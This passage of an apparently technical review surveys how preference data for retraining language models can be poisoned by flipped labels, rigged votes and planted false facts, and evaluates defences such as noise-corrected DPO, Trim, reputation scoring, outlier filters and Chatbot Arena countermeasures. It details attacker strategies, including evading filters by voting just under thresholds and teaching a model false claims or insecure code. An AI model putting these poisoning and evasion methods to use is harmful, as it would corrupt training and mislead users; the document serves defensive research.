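$$\hat L = \frac{(1-f)\,L(\text{label as recorded}) - f\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2f}$$

A flipped label swaps the two losses in this formula. In the average over correct and flipped labels, the wrong label's loss cancels and the right label's loss is multiplied by $((1-f)^2 - f^2)/(1-2f)$, which equals 1. The average loss is therefore the same as it would be with clean labels.

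In the two-output example, the correction recovers the true 75% from the observed 60%, since (60% − 30%)/(1 − 2 × 30%) = 75%. An earlier remedy, conservative DPO, adds the two losses with weights 1 − f and f instead of subtracting one from the other. This moves the estimate from 60% to 54%, further from the true 75%.

The correction makes training noisier. For a simple class of models with d adjustable weights, trained on n pairs, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the reward falls short of the best attainable by at most the order of

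$$\frac{1}{1-2f}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

When a fraction $f$ of the labels are flipped, the error still goes to zero as the data grow, provided the reference model's outputs vary in every feature the model has to learn. Matching the accuracy of clean labels takes about $1/(1-2f)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 2.8 times at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

In their main test, GPT-2 Large, a small language model, continued film reviews from the opening words. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was close to 1 for clearly positive text. They trained on 10,000 pairs after flipping each label with 40% probability. Training with the corrected loss gave an average reward of 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. They had kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, so the test contained no near-ties.

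The same correction works when training a reward model, a setup closer to Wei and Zhang's loop. The average reward was 0.94 with the correction, 0.78 without it, and 0.99 with clean labels.

The developer needs a value for the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, but in the two-output example the developer can't determine it from the labels alone. A 60% win rate for A fits an honest preference of 75% with 30% of labels flipped just as well as an honest preference of 60% with none flipped. Guessing too high can exaggerate the preference. If the honest preference were 75% and the true flip rate were 10%, A would win 70% of the comparisons, and correcting for a 30% flip rate would raise the estimated preference to 100%.

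The correction fails against flips chosen by an attacker because it assumes that errors are spread evenly across all kinds of pairs. Suppose half of the pairs compare a sharp image with a blurred one, and the other half compare an airplane with a ship. Honest raters prefer the sharp image and the airplane 75% of the time. An attacker flips 30% of all labels, choosing them at random from the airplane half. The airplane then wins only 45% of its comparisons, while the sharp image still wins 75%. A correction for a 30% flip rate changes the 45% to 37.5%, which strengthens the reversed preference. It changes the 75% to 112.5%, which no probability can match, so training would keep strengthening the preference for sharpness without limit.

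The correction has this effect because it adds f/(1 − 2f) to the strength of every recorded label's pull on the model. At the start of training, the ordinary strength is 0.5, and at a flip rate f of 30% the correction adds 0.75. A flipped label therefore pulls the model the wrong way 2.5 times as hard as in ordinary DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the correct labels more than make up for it on average. That argument holds for random flips but not for flips that an attacker concentrates.

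### Limits under arbitrary corruption

Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, do not assume that labels are flipped at random. An attacker may corrupt a fixed fraction of the pairs by reversing labels or altering the features of the outputs. Their method fits a reward model, then chooses the generative model with the best worst-case performance across the rewards that are plausible given the data, as the Pessimistic Median of MLEs does. They give several versions, which differ in how well the data must cover the possible outputs.

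The error of any such method must grow with the corrupted fraction. Suppose raters choose the better of two outputs 60% of the time, but the developer doesn't know whether A or B is better. By flipping 10% of the labels, an attacker can turn either case into an even split. The two cases then look identical, however many pairs the developer collects. The outputs differ in reward by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so in at least one of the cases the developer loses at least half of that, about 0.20. The same calculation gives an unavoidable loss of 0.02 for a corrupted fraction of 1% and 0.42 for 20%, about twice the corrupted fraction each time.

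Weak preferences are most at risk from flipped labels. Flipping 10% of the labels can hide a preference of up to 60 to 40, but it can't reverse one of 75 to 25. Retraining makes the outputs more alike, so the same fraction of flipped labels can decide more of the choices in later rounds.

### Removing the pairs where a flip would matter most

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, adapt DPO to defend against an attacker who can choose which labels to flip. Their method is designed to withstand up to B flips, where B is called the flip budget. They present it as the first DPO defence against such an attacker and group Mandal and colleagues' work with defences against random noise. That earlier work uses a reward model, but it explicitly covers deliberate attacks too.

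Their theory covers log-linear models. In such a model, a fixed program describes each output x by a list of features ψ(x), treated as a vector of length at most 1, and training adjusts only one weight per feature:

$$p(x) \propto e^{\psi(x)\cdot\theta}$$

A language model in which only the last layer is trainable is roughly of this kind.

For pair i, let $v_i = \psi(x_w) - \psi(x_l)$ be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected output, and let σ be the probability that the model currently gives to the correct label. Training on the correct label pushes the weights along $v_i$ with strength β(1 − σ), while training on the flipped label pushes them in the opposite direction with strength βσ. The difference between the two pushes is therefore $\beta v_i$, whatever the model has learned so far.

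The developer can therefore calculate, before training, how much damage a flip of each label could do. This impact score is

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert v_i\rVert$$

and never exceeds 2β. Flipping a label reverses the direction of $v_i$ but not its length, so the developer gets the same scores from the attacked data as from clean data. The score contains no evidence about whether a label is false, unlike the filters that try to identify bad samples.

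Trim removes the B pairs with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. These are comparisons between the most dissimilar outputs, so Trim may discard much of what honest raters had to say. Soft-Trim keeps every pair but gives the B highest-scoring ones less weight. The pair with rank j, counted from the highest score, gets the weight

$$e^{-(B+1-j)/\tau}$$

for j up to B, and every other pair gets 1. In the main experiment, B was 48,000 and τ was 20,000. The highest-scoring pair then had a weight of 0.09, a pair halfway down the list 0.30, and the last one nearly 1. A very small τ reproduces Trim, and a very large τ reproduces ordinary DPO.

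### What the guarantee is worth

Yang and colleagues compare training on the trimmed, attacked data with ordinary DPO on the full, clean data. The average gradient gives the direction and size of a training step, and they divide the difference between the two average gradients into a bias from the defence and the effect of the flips that survive trimming. The bias arises because discarding pairs changes the result even if every label is correct.

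Let N be the number of pairs and $s_{(j)}$ the j-th highest score. For every set of at most B flips, the theorem limits the total difference to

$$\text{bias} + \frac{B\,s_{(B+1)}}{N-B}, \qquad \text{where}\quad \text{bias} \le \frac{B\,s_{(B+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{B} s_{(j)}}{N}$$

Trim keeps only pairs with scores no higher than $s_{(B+1)}$, so every surviving flip is also within this limit. This holds even if the attacker knows the defence.

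Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens without trimming. Each flip changes the average gradient by at most $s_i/N$, so the total change under ordinary DPO is at most

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{B} s_{(j)}}{N}$$

The closed-form Trim bound includes this sum in its limit on the bias and adds two nonnegative terms, so it can never be lower than the bound for doing nothing. The same is true of the closed-form bound for Soft-Trim.

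A small example shows where trimming might still help. Suppose β = 1, the flip budget is 100, and there are 1,000 pairs, of which 100 have a score of 2 and the rest have a score of 0.5. With ordinary DPO, the attack changes the average gradient by at most 0.20. Trim lowers this limit to 0.056, but the limit on its bias is 0.25, so its total bound is 0.306. Trim has the lower bound only if its actual bias is below 0.144. If every pair had a score of 1, the limit on the attack's effect would be higher with Trim even before counting bias (0.111 against 0.100), because the same number of flips would act on a smaller dataset.

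Yang and colleagues don't state the bound for ordinary DPO, but they do say that their theorem doesn't rank the methods and that their bounds don't imply an improvement over DPO for every attacked set. The case for trimming therefore depends on the experiments and on how small the actual bias is.

A second theorem converts the gradient difference into a limit on how far the trained weights can end up from the clean result. It divides the gradient difference by the curvature μ, which measures how firmly the training data hold the weights in place. The limit applies at every training step, provided that

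- the weights stay within a fixed distance of the reference model,
- the retained pairs vary in every direction that training adjusts,
- training uses all the data at each step, with small steps and the same starting point, and
- the attacker makes no more than B flips.

The curvature can make this limit very loose. The main experiment had 384 features and β = 1. If training can move the weights in all 384 directions, μ is at most 1/384, so a gradient difference of 0.1 allows the weights to move by 38 or more. The clean solution and the attacker's target were about 40 apart, so the limit does not rule out an almost completely successful attack even when the gradient difference is small.

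### How Trim and Soft-Trim performed

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels on 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of preferences between Reddit replies. The models were log-linear, with features from a small, fixed language model. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each trained model and the one that ordinary DPO produced from clean data. The divergence is 0 if the two models give the same probabilities to the test replies, and it doesn't directly measure the quality of the replies.

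They also tested versions with a quadratic penalty, an additional term in the loss that pulls the weights back towards the reference model.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
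| Trim with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

In the column without an attack, the developer knew there were no flips and set the flip budget to zero. With a budget of 48,000 on clean data, the defense itself caused a divergence of 0.018 for Trim and 0.007 for Soft-Trim.

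Trim did best when the attacker flipped the pairs with the highest scores. Trim discards those pairs, so it removed every flip, and the only remaining effect was the 0.018 from the lost data. An attacker who knew about Trim would avoid this attack.

The targeted attack chose flips that together pushed the model towards the opposite of what clean training would have taught it. Trim removed only 42% of these flips. The other 27,768 made up 25% of the remaining labels, and Trim discarded the same number of correctly labelled, high-impact pairs. The model ended up further from the clean result than with no defence.

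Most of the protection against the targeted attack came from the penalty. Adding it to ordinary DPO reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming as well reduced it only to 0.118. The penalty also limits how much the model learns from honest feedback, which is why the divergence is 0.069 without an attack. WDPO, designed for preferences collected from a different population than the users, shows a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues' implementation also penalises distance from the reference model. Its results hardly change from one attack to another, as one would expect of a method that responds weakly to any feedback.

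The noise correction was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. The fixed effect of a flip explains both results. If A is the set of flipped pairs and f the assumed flip rate, a little algebra gives the error in the average gradient of the corrected loss as

$$\frac{\beta}{(1-2f)\,N}\left(\sum_{i\in A} v_i - f\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\right)$$

When flips are random, the two sums nearly cancel. When flips all push in a chosen direction, the sums differ by a large amount, and at a flip rate of 30% the correction multiplies that difference by 2.5.

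To test whether the impact scores mattered, Yang and colleagues compared removing the highest-scoring pairs with removing the same number at random, keeping the penalty in both cases. Removing the highest-scoring pairs gave a lower divergence under both attacks that chose which labels to flip, but random removal did better when the flips were random or absent. The scores therefore help against an attacker who favours high-impact pairs, though under the targeted attack they lowered the divergence by only 0.009.

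A smaller experiment used 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets. HH-RLHF contains dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback-Binarized contains answers that an AI model scored. The table shows the results of the targeted attack. The divergences come from a test with two replies per prompt instead of 100, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Trim | DPO with penalty | Trim with penalty |
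|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback-Binarized | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback-Binarized | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, the penalty did more harm than the attack. It was clearly worthwhile on all three datasets only when at least 20% were flipped. Trimming without the penalty was worse than ordinary DPO at 10%, 20% and 30% on every dataset, and adding trimming to the penalty changed the result by at most 0.004.

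The developer must also guess the flip budget. In another test, the attacker always flipped 20% of the labels, and Yang and colleagues chose the assumed budget that brought the model closest to one trained on clean labels. For Trim and Soft-Trim without the penalty, the best budget in 16 of 18 runs was zero, meaning no trimming. With the penalty, the best budget was usually the largest option, 32%. A real developer couldn't choose the budget this way, because the comparison requires a model trained on clean labels.

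Trim's theory doesn't extend to models that learn their own features, because the effect of a flip then changes during training. Yang and colleagues tried a very small neural network on top of fixed features, again with 30% targeted flips. Trim's result was again higher than ordinary DPO's without the penalty (0.297 versus 0.213) and lower with it (0.115 versus 0.141). Recalculating the scores every 500 steps reduced Trim's result with the penalty to 0.106. A full-size generative model has far more freedom to change its features than this network.

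### How many false labels an attacker needs

The flip budget matters only in relation to what an attacker can achieve with it, and published results seem to disagree about this. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied attacks that steer log-linear DPO to a chosen target model. In their tests on Stanford Human Preferences, the targets required 7 flips among 50 pairs or 10 among 401. In a test with 7 flips, the distance between the attacked and clean models was about 19 times the typical distance between an attacked model and its target.

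*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attacker who adds new pairs to a dataset instead of altering existing ones. According to Yang and colleagues' account of that work, the number of pairs the attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of targets. Yang and colleagues picked a few labels at random and used the model that flipping them would produce as the target, so a small set of flips was certain to reach it. The tests show that an algorithm can find such a set when one exists, but they don't show that a few flips can produce whatever model an attacker might want.

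For a fixed target, flips also become more expensive as the dataset grows. Yang and colleagues prove that the number of flips must be at least

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

where g is the total gradient of the clean loss at the target. It measures how hard the correctly labelled data pull the model back once it gets there. Doubling the dataset with pairs of the same kind roughly doubles this pull, and so doubles the minimum number of flips. What matters in both studies is therefore the fraction of false labels, and 10 flips among 401 pairs say little about a dataset of a million.

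Changing a model's preference still takes fewer flips than additions. Suppose A has won 75 of 100 comparisons with B, and an attacker wants a model that prefers B by 3 to 1. The attacker could flip 50 labels or add 200 pairs in which B wins. A flip removes a correct label as well as adding a false one, while an added pair leaves the correct labels in place and has less effect on training as the model comes to agree with it. With 1,000 comparisons split the same way, the attacker would need 500 flips or 2,000 additions.

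Which case applies depends on the attacker's access. Hostile users of a public platform can only add their own votes, so they face the harder case, and they can vote only on outputs the model generates for them. The attack is easier for someone who can alter the stored labels or who takes the place of honest workers in a paid rating team.

The direction in which flipped labels push the gradient matters as much as the number of flips. If each of 100 flips can shift the total gradient by 1, together they shift it by 100 when they all push the same way, but by only 10 when they push in unrelated directions. Yang and colleagues use such calculations to derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can reach a target. Checking these conditions requires the gradient of the clean data at that target, which the developer can't measure exactly once someone may have altered the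 labels.

The later experiments on Trim give an idea of how many labels an attacker must flip to reach an ambitious target, the opposite of what clean training would have produced. Flipping 5% of the labels left 67% to 70% of the clean data's pull on the three datasets, and flipping 30% left 10% to 17%. An attacker thus needs many false labels to completely reverse a single round of training on a large dataset, but in a retraining loop the attacker can aim for a nearby model in each round.

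## Rating the raters and removing outliers

Trim's impact score is the same whether a label is true or false, so it can't expose an attacker. People who are paid to pick badly have to do it repeatedly, so a platform that records which account cast each vote can look for that pattern in an account's history.

A reputation system uses this record to weight each account by how well its past votes agreed with trusted answers or with other raters. Outlier detection deletes votes, or whole accounts, that look too unusual. Both methods require the developer to have a standard of correct or normal voting.

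### Keeping score

In a simple reputation system, the developer hides checks among the ordinary comparisons. A check is a comparison whose right answer the developer already knows. If an account has passed s of its m checks, the developer can estimate its accuracy as (s + 1)/(m + 2), which is 50% for a new account. Putting this estimate into the Dawid–Skene weight gives

$$\log\frac{s+1}{m-s+1}$$

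A new account has a weight of 0. In the two-output model, an honest rater passes about 75 of 100 checks, which gives a weight of 1.07.

An attacker can reach the same weight by voting honestly at first. If the account has passed 75 of 100 checks, its weight returns to zero only after it fails 50 in a row. If one vote in ten is a check, the attacker casts about 500 false votes by then, all with positive weight. Counting only the latest 20 checks reduces this to about seven failed checks, or 70 false votes. But scores based on 20 checks are noisier, so at any moment about 1% of honest raters would have a weight of zero or below. The attacker could also regain trust just as quickly.

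If new accounts start with no weight, the system ignores honest newcomers until they pass some checks, but if they start with a positive weight, an attacker can abandon each discredited account and open another. The system also gains little from reversing the votes of accounts with negative weights, since an attacker has no reason to keep using them.

Comparing raters with each other requires no trusted answers, but a group of fake accounts can then make its members look reliable by agreeing with one another. Checking raters against trusted answers avoids this problem, but the checks become less effective as the model is repeatedly retrained. The model's style changes, so a comparison between first-generation outputs stands out among fifth-generation ones. A rater who recognises the checks can answer them honestly and lie everywhere else, so the developer needs new checks in every round.

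### The influence limiter

In 2007, Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed a reputation scheme for recommender systems that provably limits the damage fake accounts can do. A recommender system uses other people's ratings of an item to predict how much a target user will like it. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises the scheme and its proofs.

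The influence limiter keeps a balance for every account and works as follows:

1. An account rates an item, and the system adjusts its prediction for the target user. The account's balance limits the size of the adjustment.
2. The target user later rates the same item.
3. The system calculates how much the account's rating reduced or increased the error of the prediction.
4. It adds any reduction to the account's balance and subtracts any increase.

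The operator chooses n, the number of fake accounts to withstand, and c, the total damage to tolerate. The harm an account could do on the next item may never exceed its balance plus c/n. An account that has helped a lot can therefore do a lot of harm later, but its total harm can exceed its total help by at most c/n. An attacker with n accounts can thus do at most c net damage across all items. The proof makes mild technical assumptions about the attack, but none about how many raters are honest.

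The limiter also discards genuine information, because a new honest rater initially looks the same as a fake one. As a simplified example, suppose the error on each item lies between 0 and 1, and each account gets a fraction of full influence equal to its balance plus c/n. With n = 1,000 and c = 1, a new account starts at 0.1%. If an honest rater with full influence would reduce the error by 0.1 per item, each item multiplies their influence by 1.1, and they reach full influence after 73 items. Over those items, they could have removed 7.3 units of error at full influence, but with the limiter they remove only about 1.

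The wait grows slowly with the number of fake accounts. Designing for a million instead of a thousand doubles it to 145 items. In general, Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most on the order of log(n/c).

They also prove that no other scheme can do fundamentally better. Any system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information of this order from every genuine rater. An informed rater and a random guesser look alike until they have rated many items, so a robust system has to limit the influence of both until then. No useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to ignore everyone. A platform therefore also needs some way to make accounts scarce or expensive.

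In curated retraining, the developer could appoint trusted raters as the target user and have them judge some of the outputs that users vote on. A user would then earn influence by predicting the trusted raters' judgments. But most users would never earn much. With the numbers above, a user whose first ten votes all helped would still have only 0.26% of full influence.

A bigger problem for retraining is that the limiter counts only a rating's effect on the current prediction. Resnick and Sami leave later effects as an open problem, and in a retraining loop they cause most of the harm. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, everyone agrees that C is worst. An attacker can build up a balance by voting against C in the early rounds, then use it to promote B over A. The guarantee holds, since the early help offsets the later harm. However, C would have disappeared without the attacker's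 votes, and the shift from A to B persists in every later generation.

### Removing accounts or single votes

A developer can infer little about a rater from one odd vote. In the two-output model with K = 2 and 30% malicious raters, 56% of votes for B come from malicious raters and 44% from honest ones. Ten votes per rater on mixed pairs are far more informative. If the developer knows that honest raters prefer A, removing every account that picked B at least six times eliminates 92% of the malicious accounts and 2% of the honest ones. This reduces the malicious share of raters from 30% to about 3%.

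*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu et al., 2022) compared the two approaches experimentally. The researchers trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from both honest users ("helpers") and saboteurs ("trolls"). Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user, and half the users were trolls. The labels came from clean data, which the researchers then corrupted in various ways.

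All of their filters split the data into parts, predict each part's labels with a model trained on the other parts, and compare the predictions with the users' labels. Example-level filtering removes each label that disagrees with the prediction. User-level filtering removes all labels from users who disagree too often. A combined method removes the worst users, then the remaining users' disagreeing labels. Another method, Soft PURR, scores each label by a weighted average of its own agreement with the model and that of the user's other labels.

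The table shows the error rate of the final classifier on clean test messages.

| Filter | No trolls | Trolls flip 80% of labels | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls often label at random | Trolls send only hard unsafe messages, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| Example-level | 5% | 19% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
| User-level | 6% | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| Combined | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
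| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 17% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Removing whole users was often worse than removing single labels, since trolls label some messages correctly and the classifier needs those labels. Combining evidence about users with evidence about individual labels worked best. Against trolls who flipped 80% of their labels, the combined filter caught 83% of the troll examples, although 46% of what it removed was good data. The filters did little harm when everyone was honest.

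None of the methods did better than ordinary training in the last column, and most did worse. In this case, trolls send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and mark them all as safe. Ju and colleagues suggest that the model that checks the labels then has nothing to learn from, because the training data contain no correctly labelled examples of the same kind. The 38% for user-level filtering is puzzling, because that filter found 63% of the troll examples with no false alarms.

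Ju and colleagues also tested detection on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the researchers checked how well a safety classifier found the bad ones. Taking the user's other messages into account improved detection. This test did not involve retraining, and they say they did not study whether errors would compound or correct themselves over repeated cycles.

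A platform without account records can only filter individual examples. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this by examining the internal activity of a reward model trained on about 102,000 preference pairs. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, translates that activity into features people can interpret. From 16,384 features, *SAFER* selects 32 that differed strongly between preferred and rejected answers and that the language model GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety. It then scores each pair by how much more the preferred answer shows safe features than the rejected one does.

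Removing the lowest-scoring pairs and retraining improved the reward model's results on a safety test. Flipping the labels on a small number of the highest-scoring pairs made the model much less safe but hardly affected its ratings of ordinary chat. Flipping a label reverses the sign of the pair's score, so the filter would first remove the pairs most useful to this attacker. The filter works only if the features come from a reward model that the attack hasn't already distorted. It also relies on a standard of safety that doesn't depend on the raters, and a developer has no such standard for which of two pictures people should like.

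### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, depends on votes from strangers. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site rates the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. In the studies below, no model is retrained on these votes, but the site has the same problem of telling honest votes from hostile ones.

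*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that attackers can tell which model wrote an answer with over 95% accuracy for most models. In a simulation of the leaderboard, moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes but 206,000 prompts, because the attacker had to wait for the model to appear. A limit on prompts per user therefore makes this attack much harder. Curated retraining lacks that protection, because hostile raters see the outputs and can vote on every one.

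Attackers can also raise a model's rank on the leaderboard by rigging votes between other models. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this works because the site estimates all ratings together, so a vote between two models also affects the ratings of others. In simulations that added 20,000 rigged votes to about 1.7 million real ones, an attacker who used every comparison raised a model by about ten places, compared with four for an attacker who rigged only comparisons involving that model. A shared reward model has the same weakness, because feedback on one pair of responses can also change how it scores others.

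Min and colleagues tested three countermeasures:

- **Suspending repetitive voters.** An attacker who waits for one model may abstain in every other comparison. The defence detects long runs of identical votes and discards the user's next 200. Even when it took 100 identical votes to trigger a suspension, it removed 80% of the attacker's gain. An attacker can avoid it by voting at random in the comparisons that don't matter.
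- **Testing users against normal voters.** A statistical test checks whether a user's votes fit the usual pattern. It detected random voting and one of the two stronger attacks. When that attacker made about 20% of the votes normal, detection fell to 20%, while the gain in rank fell by less than 15%. The other strong attack was hard to detect even without such camouflage.
- **Discarding surprising votes.** If past votes give one model more than a certain chance of winning, the filter discards any vote for its opponent. Lowering this threshold from 90% to 70% reduced the gains of the two strong attacks from ten and nine places to six and seven.

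The third countermeasure works without identifying who cast a vote, so an attacker can't evade it by opening more accounts. But in a retraining loop, it would also remove honest disagreement. In the two-output model, where honest raters pick A 75% of the time, a filter with a threshold of 70% would discard every vote for B, leaving A with 100% of the remaining votes. If users later came to prefer B, the filter would keep discarding their votes, so the developer would never learn of the change. If the past votes were corrupted, the filter would preserve the corruption in the same way.

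Chatbot Arena also relies on measures that make fake votes harder to cast. Before the 2025 studies, it had bot protection, detection of malicious users and limits on how fast people could vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that the site was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. The site's operators said at the time that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the rankings. Measures like these don't depend on voters' tastes, so they are among the few that need not penalise unusual preferences. They also limit the number of accounts, which the influence limiter can't do.

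### Votes that nobody else can contradict

User-level and example-level filters both detect disagreement, so an attacker can evade them by voting on matters where no one else has expressed an opinion.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user who can only write prompts and vote on a language model's answers can teach the model false claims, including facts about an invented animal called a wag and fake financial news, and can make it write insecure code. Other users of the retrained model then receive the false claims too. The attack worked with DPO and with KTO, a similar method that learns from single answers marked good or bad.

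The first experiment tested how much preference training can teach a model by putting the poisoned examples directly into the training set, where they made up 10% of 2,000 examples. After training, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open answers. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the attack.

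No honest user has voted on wags, so the attacker's votes don't conflict with anyone else's. The attacker could vote normally on everything else and keep a good reputation. Example-level filtering faces the same difficulty as with Ju and colleagues' hard unsafe messages, because the rest of the data contain nothing about wags.

Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. For label flips, however, the share mattered, because honest votes on the same question counteracted the flipped ones. When only the attacker votes on a question, no honest votes counteract the attack, however much other data the developer collects.

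A limit on votes per account would help more here than a test for unusual votes. The attacker needs 200 votes in an experiment of this size, so if each account could contribute at most 20 to the training set, the attacker would need ten accounts. Hillel and colleagues trained the model for one round, so their results don't show whether the false claims would fade or spread if the model retrained on its own answers.

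### Minority tastes and inconspicuous attackers

Wei and Zhang object that outlier detection, as a defence for curated retraining, can remove the genuine preferences of minority groups, and that their attack already takes detection into account. They argue both points without testing a filter against the attack.

The first objection is that the filters also remove honest users with minority preferences. Suppose 30% of users honestly like B as much as the others like A. The filter that removed 92% of malicious accounts would also remove 92% of these users, because their votes look the same, and would reduce their share of the remaining accounts to about 3%. A K = 2 loop would eventually drive B out even without filtering, but the filter would make this happen much faster.

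The votes alone can't separate the two groups, so the developer needs other evidence about the accounts, such as whether they belong to real customers or whether one person controls many of them. Removing accounts for being fake, rather than for having unusual tastes, can spare a real minority.

The second objection concerns the way Wei and Zhang's attack chooses labels to flip. It minimises

$$\mathrm{Cov}\left[e^{R}, e^{\tilde R}\right] + \text{weight} \times \text{distance}(R, \tilde R)$$

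where R is the reward model learned from genuine labels and $\tilde R$ is the one learned after the flips. A negative covariance makes the attack harmful. The distance measures how differently the two reward models score the current outputs, so penalising it keeps the corrupted model looking normal.

The best reply is that an attacker who must look like an honest rater has to vote like one much of the time, which limits the damage. If the filter removes accounts with six or more votes for B out of ten, an attacker who knows the rule can pick B exactly five times and never lose an account. With 30% malicious raters, A then wins about 68% of mixed pairs, compared with 60% when the malicious raters follow their own preferences and there is no filter. Attackers who pick B only half the time can't reverse the loop at K = 2, whatever their share, as long as some honest raters remain.

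The reply is weaker when honest raters only slightly prefer A. If they pick A only 55% of the time, many will pick B six times out of ten by chance. To keep wrongful removals below 3%, the developer would have to remove only raters who pick B at least eight times. Attackers could then pick B seven times, and with 30% malicious raters, A would win only about 48% of mixed pairs, so repeated retraining would slowly shift the model towards B. This would harm honest users less, since they like B almost as much, but such close choices become more common as retraining continues.

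Min and colleagues' experiments on Chatbot Arena come closest to measuring how much attackers lose by hiding. Their attacker escaped most detection by giving up less than 15% of the gain. The filter on surprising votes reduced attackers' gains more, but even with the threshold at 70% they kept 60% to 78% of the leaderboard places they gained at 90%. An attacker on a generative model might face a different trade-off.

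Wei and Zhang's results offer a hint about generative models. One of their attacks tries many sets of flips, records the harm and distance for each, and keeps those that no other set beats on both measures. These sets could be used to plot the trade-off, but the main results include only one, which has a low sum of the two measures. In the single-round comparison, that set did the most damage, with an average reward of 5.47 against 5.56 and 5.60 for the two attacks that ignored distance. Staying close to the genuine reward therefore didn't visibly weaken the attack, though the attacks also searched for flips in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staying close.

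The distance penalty hides the attack only from checks on the final reward model, which it keeps close to the genuine one. It doesn't make individual votes or accounts look normal. Wei and Zhang's simulation has no accounts for a filter to examine, but real recruits would have them. If all accounts vote equally often, an attacker who wants to flip 20% of all labels without flipping more than 40% of any account's labels needs to control half of the accounts. Limiting each account to 25% would raise this to 80%. If opening accounts isn't free, a user-level filter can therefore make the attack much more expensive even if it never identifies an attacker.

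## Mixing fixed real data into every generation

Weights, filters and account limits all try to improve the feedback. A developer can also limit how much of the training set the feedback controls, by adding a fixed collection of trusted data to every generation. If this reference data makes up a share α of the training set and has the distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$, exact retraining gives

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \alpha\, p_{\text{ref}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_t(x)\, H_t(x)$$

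where $p_t(x) H_t(x)$ is the distribution of the picks. At α = 0 this is the plain loop. At α = 1 the model reproduces the reference data every time and the raters have no influence.

Raters can keep an output out of the picks but can't remove it from the reference data, so every retrained model gives each output at least α times its reference probability, where α is the reference data's share of the training data. If frogs make up 10% of the reference images and α is 50%, at least 5% of the output will be frogs, whatever the raters do.

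### From model collapse to curated loops

The idea of mixing in real data comes from research on retraining loops in which nobody selects the outputs. A model trained only on its own unselected outputs tends to lose quality or variety over the generations, a problem called model collapse. According to Ferbach and colleagues, Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2024 that including real data in every generation can keep such a loop near the best available model of that data, but their proof required that less than a third of the training set be generated. Ferbach and colleagues extended the proof to any generated share, provided that the best available model is close enough to the real distribution and the loop starts near that model. If the model can represent the real data perfectly, the upper bound on the remaining error (a KL divergence) is multiplied each round by roughly the square of the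 generated share, so it falls by about a factor of four when half the data is generated.

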